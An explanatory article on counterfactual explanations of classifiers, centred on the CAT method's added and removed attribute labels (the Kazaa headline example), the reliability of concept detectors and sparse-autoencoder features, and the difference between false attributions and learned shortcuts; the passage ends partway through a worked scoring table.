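# Explaining a classifier by the attributes that flip its prediction

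## What an explanation by added and removed attributes claims

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes. It might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "healthy". Most classifiers of text and images are now neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers learned in training. Nobody can tell by reading those numbers why one headline was classified as sports and another as business, so researchers in explainable AI build methods that explain predictions after they are made, often one at a time.

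One family of these methods works by changing the input. The method makes small edits until the classifier gives a different answer, then lists in plain words what the input gained and lost, for example "more hockey, less cryptography". The edited input is a *counterfactual*, and the change of class is a *flip*. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, write the search for a counterfactual as an optimisation problem:

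$$\arg\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ the original input, $y'$ a class other than the one $x$ received, and $d$ a measure of how far apart two inputs are. In their example, changing "I loved the movie" to "I hated the movie" changes the classifier's prediction from positive to negative. A reader learns that the prediction depended on the verb. They also ask that a counterfactual be plausible, meaning that it looks like an input the classifier could receive in ordinary use.

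### One headline

AG News is a collection of short news texts that researchers use to train and test classifiers. According to the survey *Deep Learning Based Text Classification* (2020), it holds 120,000 training texts and 7,600 test texts. Each belongs to one of four classes: world, business, sports or sci-tech. In *Let the CAT out of the bag*, Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues (2021) used their method, Contrastive Attributed explanations for Text (CAT), to explain the predictions of classifiers trained on this collection.

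One of their inputs was "Kazaa Owner Cheers File-Swapping Decision". Kazaa was a file-sharing program whose maker, Sharman Networks, faced a lawsuit from entertainment companies. CBS News reported an appeals ruling on two rival services that might influence the case, and this is probably the decision in the headline. CAT replaced a single word:

| | Headline | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Kazaa Owner Cheers **File**-Swapping Decision | sci-tech |
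| Counterfactual | Kazaa Owner Cheers **Salary**-Swapping Decision | sports |

Beside the edit, CAT lists six labels: +for sale, +baseball, +hockey, −arts, −windows, −cryptography ("windows" is the Microsoft operating system).

Each label stands for an *attribute*, a property people can name, such as a topic, an object or a style. Many papers say "concept" instead. The classifier has outputs only for its four classes, not for hockey or cryptography, so the labels come from *attribute detectors*, separate models that score how strongly an attribute is present in an input. Chemmengath and colleagues used 42 attributes, 22 from the news categories of HuffPost and 20 from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to internet discussion groups.

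Write $\zeta_i(x)$ for the score that the detector gives attribute $i$ on text $x$. CAT reports the attribute as added if

$$\zeta_i(x') - \zeta_i(x) > \tau$$

and as removed if the difference is below $-\tau$. The number $\tau$ is the *reporting threshold*. Chemmengath and colleagues set it to 0.3 for the HuffPost attributes and to 0.05 for the Newsgroups ones. Five of the six labels on the Kazaa headline, all except "arts", are Newsgroups topics, so a shift of little more than 0.05 was enough to put each of them on the list.

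### Why add labels at all

The most familiar explanations of a classifier point to parts of the input. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour near one input and reports which words or image regions carry weight in that model. A saliency map uses derivatives to measure how fast the output changes with each part of the input. Either method could mark "File" as the word that made the classifier label the Kazaa headline sci-tech, but wouldn't show what could be added to the headline to change the label to sports.

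Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, argued that people routinely explain things by what is absent. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the doctor settles on flu because the patient has no sputum or chills. They borrowed two terms from medicine. A *pertinent positive* is a factor whose presence is enough to justify the classification, and a *pertinent negative* is one that must be absent for the classification to hold. In their example of a handwritten 3, the pertinent negative is a small horizontal line at the top. Adding that line makes the network classify the image as a 5.

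To find a pertinent negative, Dhurandhar and colleagues look for an addition $\delta$ to the input $x_0$ that minimises

$$c \cdot \max\Big\{[\mathrm{Pred}(x_0+\delta)]_{t_0} - \max_{i \neq t_0}[\mathrm{Pred}(x_0+\delta)]_i,\; -\kappa\Big\} + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 + \gamma\,\|x_0+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x_0+\delta)\|_2^2$$

The first term compares the score of the original class $t_0$ with that of the highest-scoring other class, and it stops falling once that class leads by a margin $\kappa$. The two norms keep the addition small and confine it to few features. AE is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce ordinary images. The last term penalises results that AE reproduces badly, since those probably do not look like real digits. The search can only add to the image, so its answer describes what the image lacks. When the team fed the altered inputs back to the classifiers,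 the class changed every time, for digits, company invoices and brain scans.

"+hockey" derives from the pertinent negative, since the headline lacked it and the class changes when it appears. Removed attributes are less like pertinent positives. A pertinent positive is enough by itself to keep the original class, while "−cryptography" means only that a score fell.

For an image, Dhurandhar and colleagues obtain a patch of pixels, which somebody still has to interpret. A counterfactual text without labels also needs interpreting. The reader has to work out whether "Salary" matters because athletes' pay is in the news, because the word belongs to business generally, or only because "File" has gone. Chemmengath and colleagues offer the labels as help with words like these, which can point to several topics. They also hope that labels will help readers see what many edits have in common. Suppose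 a company's chatbot sorts customers' messages with a gender bias. One counterfactual drops a pronoun and another swaps a gendered noun, and no single edit looks alarming. If all the edits change the same attribute, such as motherhood, the pattern is easier to see.

There is some evidence that named concepts help people. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes an experiment on captioned photographs, such as a cab with the word "cab" underneath. One network relied on the object and another on the caption, and fifty people tried to work out which network used which cue. Almost everyone got it right with concept scores, compared with 52% with saliency maps, which is about the rate expected from guessing. The comparison somewhat favours concepts, because the experimenters knew beforehand which two cues mattered.

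Chemmengath and colleagues ran two user studies in which a total of 75 participants saw an explanation and guessed which class the classifier had given the original headline. Participants rated CAT well above a version of it without attributes, especially for understandability. But these results provide little evidence about whether the labels are true. Anyone who reads "−cryptography" will guess that the original headline was classified as sci-tech, and the guess will often be right even if cryptography plays no part in the classifier's computation.

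### Three claims in one line

The Kazaa explanation combines three claims. The *flip claim* is that replacing "File" with "Salary" changes the prediction. The *change claim* is that baseball, hockey and the other attributes actually rose or fell between the two headlines. The *causal claim* is that these changes made the classifier switch its prediction to sports. A reader takes in all three at once, but each depends on different evidence.

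Anyone with access to the classifier can test whether the edit flips the prediction by running the classifier on both headlines. This quick check matters because some methods often fail it. On 500 AG News headlines, Chemmengath and colleagues found that GYC, an earlier generator of counterfactuals, flipped the prediction 42% of the time, compared with 100% for CAT. McAleese and Keane found that large language models write natural-sounding counterfactuals that often fail to change the classifier's prediction. Even when an edit flips the prediction, it may not be the smallest one that does, and Chemmengath and colleagues concede that their search may miss smaller edits.

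The change claim depends on the detectors. The hockey score rose by more than 0.05, but this supports a statement about the headline only as far as the detector recognises hockey. There is reason to doubt the detectors here, because "Salary-Swapping" has nothing to do with hockey or baseball, and "File-Swapping" has nothing to do with encryption. The HuffPost set also includes a "sports" attribute, which does not appear in the explanation. If the published list is complete, the sports score rose by no more than 0.3, even though the classifier had just moved the headline to sports.

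The Newsgroups detector uses a single model to score all twenty topics, which suggests how "+hockey" could appear even if no hockey content was added. If the scores are probabilities that sum to one, as is usual for such models, a drop in the cryptography score must raise the combined score of the other topics. Good test accuracy would not remove this concern. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that detectors that take a network's internal activity as input often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept.

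Even if the detectors are right and the second headline is more about hockey, that change may not have caused the flip. Replacing a word changes everything associated with it, and the classifier may have responded to any of those changes. CAT's search also favours edits that change at least one detector score by a large amount, so some attribute will usually change alongside the flip whether or not the classifier uses it.

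Chemmengath and colleagues go further in interpreting the example, writing that the classifier "considers Kazaa a sports team because of the change". That may be right, but "Owner", "Salary" and "Decision" could all come from a story about a pay dispute in a league, so the prediction may not have depended on the name. They don't report testing this by replacing Kazaa with a well-known software company and running the classifier again. If the headline were still classified as sports, their interpretation would be much less plausible.

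A cue can be strongly associated with an answer in the training data even if a classifier trained on that data doesn't use it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) examined natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. It searched the training data for surface cues that go with particular answers. One of the strongest was "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second, with an odds ratio of 10.01. The language models BERT and RoBERTa were both trained on this data, but neither used that cue. The search selected ten cues, and edits that removed a cue but kept the meaning confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. The two models therefore relied on different sets of cues despite being trained on the same data, and studying the data alone would not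 have revealed this difference.

The causal claim requires experiments of this kind, but they also have limits. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that an edit cannot hold every other property of a text fixed. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues instead erase concepts from the network's internal representation of an image and look for the smallest set whose erasure changes the prediction. For some pictures of ships, the set is "bay", with a positive sign, and "countryside", with a negative one. The result resembles a list of added and removed attributes, but the order is reversed, because they manipulate the concepts first and then check whether the prediction flips. Even so, erasing one concept can disturb others. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark that compares concept explanations of language models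 with reference causal effects, reports substantial room for improvement across the methods it covers.

### False attribution and learned shortcuts

Suppose an explanation of an X-ray classifier names a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. One of two quite different things has gone wrong, and people call both "spurious."

An explanation may be wrong. A *false attribution* names an attribute that did not change or that the classifier does not use. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, produced such cases under controlled conditions. For a network that estimates bone age from hand X-rays, they could paste a hospital tag onto images and count how often it moved the prediction to a chosen class. They called a network normal if the tag and the other planted cues each did this less than 10% of the time.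 On images with a planted cue, methods that highlight important pixels were prone to indicate reliance on the cue even in normal networks.

Alternatively, the explanation may be right and the classifier at fault. A *learned shortcut* is a cue that the classifier uses even though it is only accidentally correlated with the right answer. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe a case from 2021 in which networks learned to detect a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted the laterality markers, the small letters that show which side of the body is which. To test whether the networks relied on them, the researchers swapped the markers between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. This changed the output much more than swapping random patches of the same size,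 so the networks did rely on the markers. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the markers indicated the source. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

The two reports would look the same, since each picks out a mark at the edge of an X-ray. An experiment on the classifier, such as pasting or swapping the mark, shows whether the classifier uses the mark but not whether it should. Oh and Jin stress that the maps highlighted the markers in the same way as cloudy patches of lung, and that telling the two apart required knowing where the images came from and what radiologists examine. Some cases need little expertise, such as two that Delzer and Bender (2026) mention in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, where one network recognised horses by a copyright tag and another recognised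 wolves by snow.

An auditor deciding whether a classifier is fit for use needs to tell a shortcut from a false attribution because the remedies differ. A classifier that relies on a shortcut needs new data or retraining, and an auditor who dismisses the shortcut as an error in the explanation approves a defective classifier for the next hospital. If the attribution is false, the detectors need improving, and retraining the classifier is wasted effort. In a small example from film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava found words strongly associated with positive or negative reviews, but the tests confirmed none of them as a shortcut. Retraining against these words anyway barely changed accuracy, which was 91.85% instead of 92.07%.

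Looking at explanations is a poor substitute for such tests. Adebayo and colleagues showed 200 people explanations of a dog-breed classifier's predictions and asked whether they would recommend it for use. None of the explanation methods they tried helped participants detect a planted cue they hadn't been warned about.

When an explanation uses labels, an auditor also needs to check who chose the attributes. Chemmengath and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could mislabel the detectors or leave sensitive attributes off the list. If nobody has built a detector for gender, "−gender" will never appear in an explanation, however heavily the classifier relies on gender.

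## Choosing the attributes and training their detectors

The choice of attributes partly determines the explanation before the classifier is run. Researchers have taken attributes from existing dataset labels, domain experts, language models and from inside neural networks.

### Where the list comes from

Borrowing labels from an existing dataset takes little work, because the dataset also supplies the examples needed to train a detector. The HuffPost collection that Chemmengath and colleagues used for CAT holds about 200,000 headlines in 41 categories. They merged overlapping categories, such as "food & drink" and "taste", dropped those that weren't standard topics, and kept 22. The rest of their attributes came from about 18,000 newsgroup posts. Once trained, the detectors work with any classifier of similar texts, but they help much less when the classifier's task has little to do with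 news. Chemmengath and colleagues concede that "good explanations require good attributes". When a classifier sorts Yelp reviews into positive and negative, for example, the edit that flips its prediction is often a negation, which no news topic describes.

An expert can write a list of attributes for a particular task. In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021) use a general list of 170 concepts to explain why an image classifier mislabelled a picture. The list includes objects (a mirror), settings (snow), textures (stripes) and qualities of the picture (blurriness). For a classifier of skin conditions, they added concepts that might differ between clinics' photographs, such as blur, brightness, contrast, zoom, skin colour and hair. A dermatologist could propose these without knowing any machine learning, and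 software can produce many of the training examples by blurring or brightening ordinary photographs. However, experts list only the causes they already suspect.

Language models can propose attributes after reading a sample of the data. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, mention several tools for this, including LLooM and SEAL. LLooM extracts high-level concepts from unstructured text. SEAL finds groups of inputs that a model handles badly and describes each group in words. Topic models, an older technique, find sets of words that tend to occur in the same documents, and a person then names each set. Chemmengath and colleagues suggest using topic models when no labelled categories exist.

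All these lists describe texts or pictures, and the classifier may have learned something from them that isn't on the lists. Ravuru and Srivastava examined two language models that had the same training data but relied on different cues, which is a reason to take the attributes from the classifier itself.

### Features from inside the network

A neural network represents each word or piece of a word as a long row of numbers, the outputs of individual neurons. A single neuron is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated things. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of an older language model, GPT-2 XL. To score each description, they had a language model use it to predict the neuron's activity. According to Feldhus and Kopf, only about 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or better, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

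A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that rewrites the row of numbers as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on the inner activity of an AG News classifier. The layer they chose has 768 numbers for each piece of text. Their dictionary has 6,144 entries, of which only 8 can be active at a time. In symbols,

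$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Here $h$ is the original row of 768 numbers and $z$ is the row of 6,144. TopK keeps the eight largest values and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to bring the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible. This requires no labels. Because at most eight entries can be nonzero for each piece of text, the autoencoder reconstructs $h$ most accurately if each entry captures a pattern that recurs across many texts.

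Each entry of $z$ is a *feature*, and its value gives the strength of the pattern. The matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a direction in the classifier's internal representation. A direction that stands for an attribute is a *concept vector*, and here nobody has to define the attributes to get the vectors. One feature that Kerrigan and colleagues found is active on sports statistics, and the classifier assigns a high probability of sports to texts that activate it. Other features had no clear pattern. When five doctoral students tried the tool, they sometimes couldn't reproduce a feature's activity by pasting a snippet from its examples into a test box, because words outside the snippet had contributed to the activity.

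Most of a network's features have nothing to do with any one classification. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) therefore train the autoencoder on the classifier's own dataset, which takes 10,000 to 100,000 sentences. They train it together with a small classifier that has to reproduce the original model's decisions from a subset of the features, so the features that matter collect in that subset. From GPT-J, a language model they had fine-tuned on AG News, they obtained concepts such as "Tech-Corporations" and "Cybersecurity-Spam". Either describes a headline about a file-sharing company better than "cryptography" does. They compared their method with four others on seven language models and four datasets. Its features were the most coherent but ranked second on how much removing a feature changed the predictions, so the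 most readable attributes are not always the most influential.

### How accurate the automatic names are

Each feature starts as a numbered column and needs a name. The usual method is to show a language model the snippets on which the feature is most active and ask for a short description. These descriptions can be much more specific than a list of topics. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a feature named "Critical Reception of Media", where a topic list might have only "Reviews". Another is named "Rosetta & Rose Entities", and its examples mention a translation program called Rosetta and a school called Rosemont, which probably share only the letters "Rose". *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes using a language model to filter out some of the less useful features. The model checks every name, keeps those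 that refer to a concept, topic, object or style, and discards those about grammar or formatting.

Automatic names tend to be too broad. Suppose a feature is active on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the sample follows "Hello", the language model will probably name the feature "Tom", and the name will pass a test on similar text. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives this example and describes an informal check. A language model turned the names of some features into search patterns, and the researchers compared the matches with the features' activity. About half the names had an F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses) of at least 99.5 out of 100, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

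Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without naming them. They showed a language model snippets that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new snippets activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 (about 6%) responded to at most half of the new snippets, including 23 that responded to at most a fifth. In a blind check, people rated 79% of the snippets that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for real examples, so the failures were mostly due to the features rather than the snippets. The 6% share is modest, but they had already excluded nearly 80% of the features they sampled because these were too rare or stopped responding when the snippet was shortened.

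One known cause is *feature absorption*. When a dictionary has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, training can leave the mathematics feature inactive on sentences about algebra, because two active features are penalized more than one. This would be especially misleading in a list of added and removed attributes. If an edit turned a sentence about mathematics in general into one about algebra, the mathematics feature could switch off, and the explanation would read "−mathematics" even though the sentence was still about mathematics.

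A feature's name can also be accurate in one language and inaccurate in another, and the name doesn't show this. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, took 300 sentences and selected features that had names describing content and were active on both the English version and a Russian paraphrase. Those features missed the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in a reworded English sentence. Karne treats this ratio as an upper bound because the selection favoured English and Russian. A second comparison avoids that problem by using Serbian's two alphabets, Latin and Cyrillic. Converting text from one to the other changes only the script, yet the features missed the Cyrillic version up to 1.35 times as often as the Latin one.

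In all these errors, the feature covers less than its name suggests. So "+algebra" in an explanation is fairly good evidence that some algebra has appeared, but the absence of "algebra" is poor evidence that nothing algebraic changed. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, counts a name as weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples that activate the feature. Strong support also requires testing the feature on near misses, which are texts that resemble those with the attribute but lack it. The survey also cites experiments in which features from networks with random weights scored about as well for interpretability as features from trained ones, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the network learned the concept.

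Simpler detectors may do better for attributes that people can already define. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) reports a test in which researchers picked the best single sparse feature for each class on 600 texts and measured how well it recognised the class on 1,200 others. They did the same with coordinates of the model's representation that had no sparse training. The coordinates did better in all 18 comparisons, though sometimes only by a tiny margin. It makes sense to use a sparse autoencoder to discover attributes nobody thought of, then train an ordinary detector on labelled examples of the ones worth keeping.

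### Training a detector

Abid and colleagues usually train a detector on 100 images that show the attribute and 100 that don't. They run each image through the network up to its second-to-last layer, which turns the image into a list of numbers $b(x)$. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups, then finds the flat boundary that best divides the positive examples from the negative ones. The detector's score is

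$$d(x) = c \cdot b(x) + \phi$$

where $c$ is a vector of length one at right angles to the boundary and $\phi$ is an offset. A positive score means that the image lies on the side where the attribute is present. The vector $c$ is again a concept vector, this time learned from labelled examples.

A detector of this kind needs access to the classifier's internal activity. CAT's detectors do not, because they read the text themselves. Chemmengath and colleagues built them from DistilBERT, a compact language model, and used two designs. Each HuffPost attribute has its own yes-or-no detector, while the 20 newsgroup topics share a single model. In their usual forms, the two designs turn raw scores $s_i$ into reported scores $\zeta_i$ in different ways:

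$$\zeta_i^{\text{yes/no}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_i}}, \qquad \zeta_i^{\text{many-way}} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A yes-or-no score depends only on its own attribute, so a headline about a hockey player's trial can score high for both sports and crime, and a headline about nothing on the list can score low for everything. Many-way scores add up to one, so a fall in one raises the total of the others. This could produce a label like the "+hockey" on the Kazaa headline. Suppose a headline scores 0.60 for cryptography and 0.06 for hockey, and an edit removes a word that suggested cryptography, lowering that score to 0.20. The combined score of the other nineteen topics rises from 0.40 to 0.80, and if their raw scores haven't changed, each topic's score doubles. Hockey rises to 0.12, and because the increase of 0.06 exceeds CAT's reporting threshold of 0.05, the explanation shows "+hockey".

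Yes-or-no detectors need negative examples, which can far outnumber the positive ones. If 22 topics are about equally common, a detector that always answers no is right 95% of the time. Chemmengath and colleagues therefore sampled the negatives so that they made up at most 80% of the training data. Some negatives may also be mislabeled, because each HuffPost headline has only one category. A headline filed under "politics" can serve as a negative example for "women" even if it is about a female senator.

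The standard check on a detector is its accuracy on examples held out from training. Abid and colleagues discarded any detector with accuracy below 0.7, which left 168 of their 170 concepts. They chose this threshold because it worked well in practice, and found that most detectors pass it with 100 training examples. Chemmengath and colleagues report the training settings for CAT's detectors but not their held-out accuracy, so readers cannot tell whether the "hockey" detector is more accurate than the "cryptography" detector.

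A cut-off of 0.7 is lenient. Guessing would achieve 0.5 on a test with equal numbers of positives and negatives, and most attributes are much rarer in practice. If 50 of 1,000 images contain a dog, a detector that is right 70% of the time on images with and without dogs will find 35 of the 50. It will also report a dog in 285 of the other 950 images, so only about one report in nine will be correct.

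### How the dataset changes the explanation

A detector can pass its accuracy test and still depend heavily on its training images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two different image sets to explain one classifier, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The sets were ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), both with objects labelled by people.

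One of their three methods looks for the combination of labelled objects that best predicts the classifier's output. For the class "hockey arena", the most important objects included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink when the labels came from ADE20k, but were a plaything and a road when they came from Pascal. Another method names each neuron after the object it responds to most. About half of the 123 neurons received very different names depending on the dataset (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix). For example, neuron 239 was named "pool table" with one dataset and "horse" with the other.

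They also trained concept vectors for 32 objects on both ADE20k and Pascal. The detectors recognised the objects well, with an average AUC (a score on which 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect) of 92% on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. Yet the two vectors for the same object were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction. The detectors may still agree about photographs, since many directions in a space of several hundred dimensions can separate the same examples. But the difference matters for methods that explain a prediction by moving an image along a concept vector, because the two vectors move it in different directions.

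Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is the make-up of the image sets. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to be close-ups of a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show whole rooms. The researchers recommend labelling attributes in data that resembles the classifier's training data, but acknowledge that few suitable datasets exist. CAT's newsgroup detectors fall far short of this recommendation, since they learned "hockey" from forum posts and then scored news headlines.

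Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many attributes are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. They measured difficulty by normalised average precision, a score that adjusts for some things being rarer than others. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" suggests that the classifier recognises the toilet and infers the bathroom from it, which is doubtful if toilets are harder to recognise than bathrooms.

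| | Median score, attributes | Median score, classes |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

The class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, compared with 39.9% for the attribute "toilet", 18.8% for "shower" and 11.1% for "bathtub". In a sample of ten scene classes, every explanation used at least one attribute that was harder to learn than the class. The comparison somewhat favours the classes, because the scene classifier had a large dataset made for its task, whereas the attribute detectors were simple linear models, some trained on little more than ten positive examples. A low score may therefore reflect a lack of examples, and the classifier might still represent the attribute. Either way, a detector with such a low score is a poor basis for an explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues propose using only attributes that are easier to learn than the classes, which is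 a stricter test than a fixed cut-off of 0.7. They tested each method on only one classifier, so the size of these effects for other classifiers is uncertain.

Their third question was how many attributes people can handle. They recruited 125 people online and showed most of them explanations made of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Participants marked the concepts they could see in a photograph and then guessed which of four classes the classifier had chosen. A comparison group saw ten example images for each class instead.

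| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | n/a | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% of the participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Some methods at the time used more than a thousand. The limit applies only to the concepts a reader sees. CAT chooses from 42 attributes but showed six for the Kazaa headline, well within the range people accept.

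In the guessing task, concepts gave people little or no advantage over plain examples. Participants had to find up to 32 concepts in a photograph and work out what they implied. The results are less encouraging than those of Yeh and colleagues, whose participants only had to choose between two known cues.

### When the right attribute is not on the list

These methods select the listed attributes that best account for the change in prediction. If the right attribute is not on the list, they select a related one and cannot indicate that the right one is missing. When Abid and colleagues deleted "bed" from their list, the explanations for a classifier that relied on beds named "sofa", "bedclothes" and "headboard" instead.

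The named concept may be only distantly related to the missing one. For photographs of skin, Abid and colleagues' method sometimes named "water" or "ashcan", probably because the vectors for these concepts resemble some skin texture that the list didn't cover. They expect users to discard such suggestions easily. Users can do that with "ashcan", but "sofa" is believable, and a user who doesn't know about the beds has no reason to doubt it.

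CAT has a similar case with the input "Perfect start for France in Federation Cup", which the classifier labelled sports. Replacing "Federation" with "Microsoft" changed the prediction to sci-tech. The Federation Cup was a tennis tournament, and neither of CAT's borrowed lists includes tennis. The explanation lists −hockey, −motorcycles, −space, −politics and +cryptography. A reader can guess that "−hockey" stands for sport in general, but "−motorcycles" is harder to interpret. The many-way detector makes this worse because it has no "none of these" option.

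Abid and colleagues suggest extending the list as users learn which concepts a task requires. Extending it can also help test a doubtful label. If somebody suspects that "sofa" stands for another concept, such as "bed", they can train a detector for "bed", add it to the list and run the explanation again. If "bed" then replaces "sofa" in the explanation, "sofa" was probably a substitute for "bed".

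## Finding a text edit that flips the prediction

After training its detectors, CAT must find an edit for them to score. BERT, the language model CAT uses to propose new words, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 entries, so a six-word headline has about 180,000 possible one-word replacements. Most of these produce nonsense or don't change the prediction.

Some edits that flip the prediction are easier to learn from than others. Chemmengath and colleagues give the headline "Many technologies may be a waste of time and money, researcher says", which their classifier labelled sci-tech. Replacing "technologies" with "jobs" changes the prediction to business, and so does replacing "time" with "investment". They find the second edit less intuitive, because "technologies" is still there and "money" already suggested investment. The detectors are supposed to settle such choices by favouring an edit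 that clearly changes a few attribute scores over one that changes none. An engineer looking for weaknesses might still prefer the second edit, because it shows that one financial word can outweigh "technologies".

### The 42 topics

CAT can only report attributes from this list:

| Source | Attributes |
|---|---|
| HuffPost (22) | arts, black voices, comedy, crime, education, entertainment, environment, fifty, food, home & living, Latino voices, money, parenting, politics, queer voices, religion, science, sports, travel, weddings, women, world |
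| 20 Newsgroups (20) | atheism, autos, baseball, Christian, computer, cryptography, electronics, for sale, graphics, guns, hockey, Mac hardware, medicine, Mideast, motorcycles, politics, religion, space, Windows (two separate topics) |

"Politics" and "religion" are on both lists, and the explanations don't show which detector a label came from. The reporting threshold is much lower for Newsgroups scores (0.05) than for HuffPost scores (0.3). In one of the published examples, changing "Factory" to "population" in a headline about US growth produces "+politics", which could mean a large change in the HuffPost score or a slight change in the Newsgroups score.

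### How CAT searches

CAT first ranks the words of the headline by their influence on the prediction. Chemmengath and colleagues suggest doing this with Integrated Gradients, which moves from an empty input $\bar e$ to the real input $e$ in small steps and adds up how strongly the classifier responds along the way. Both inputs are lists of numbers, because the classifier converts words to numbers before it does anything else. The number in position $i$ contributes

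$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (e_i - \bar e_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_y\big(\bar e + \alpha(e-\bar e)\big)}{\partial e_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $f_y$ is the classifier's score for the class it predicted. Adding up the contributions of all the numbers that belong to a word gives the influence of that word.

This step needs the classifier's derivatives. Chemmengath and colleagues describe CAT as a black-box method, which normally means it uses only the classifier's outputs. The description fits only if the user ranks the words without derivatives, for example with LIME.

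CAT then blanks out an influential word and uses BERT to fill the gap. BERT was trained to fill gaps in ordinary text, so most of its suggestions are plausible in context. CAT keeps the $k$ most likely suggestions, which must have included "Salary" when it blanked out "File" in the Kazaa headline. To insert a word, CAT puts a blank before or after an influential word and fills it in the same way. Chemmengath and colleagues also list deletion as a possible edit, but they describe no step for it in the search.

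CAT runs every candidate through the classifier and all 42 detectors, then combines the results into one score. If one change isn't enough, CAT takes the $k$ best candidates and edits each again, for as many rounds as there are words to change. A long headline about corruption in Nigeria needed more than one change to move from world to business. The paper gives no value for $k$ and no limit on the number of rounds.

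### What the formula rewards

Write $\Delta_i$ for the change in detector $i$'s score between the original text $x$ and the edited text $x'$, and $N$ for the number of attributes whose scores change by more than the reporting threshold $\tau$. CAT looks for the $x'$ that maximises

$$\max_i |\Delta_i| \;-\; \beta N \;+\; \lambda\Big(\max_{j\neq y} f_j(x') - f_y(x)\Big) \;+\; \eta F \;-\; \nu D$$

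The first term is the largest change, up or down, in any detector's score. The second subtracts $\beta$ points for each of the $N$ attributes that the explanation lists. Chemmengath and colleagues want at least one attribute to change, so there is something to report, but only a few, so the list stays short.

The third term takes the highest score after the edit among classes other than the original class $y$, and subtracts the score $y$ had before the edit. The subtracted score is the same for every candidate, so the term rewards a high score for some other class. The fourth term rewards fluent text, since $F$ is the likelihood that BERT gives to $x'$. The last term subtracts $\nu$ for each of the $D$ words inserted, deleted or replaced.

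Chemmengath and colleagues chose the weights by generating explanations for 50 training examples and judging them by eye. They settled on $\beta = 3$, $\lambda = 5$, $\eta = 1$ and $\nu = 2$ for all datasets.

An invented example shows how the terms interact. Suppose a classifier gives the headline "Phone maker sues former designer" a probability of 0.80 for sci-tech and 0.15 for business. Replacing "designer" with "investor" raises business to 0.75 and raises the score of the HuffPost "money" detector by 0.50. Replacing it with "supplier" raises business to 0.65, and no detector's score moves past its threshold; the largest change is 0.10, again for "money". Both edited headlines have a fluency of 0.20.

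| Term | "investor" | "supplier" |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in a detector's score | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Reported attributes, at −3 each | −3.00 | 0.00 |
| Score of the new class minus 0.80, times 5 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
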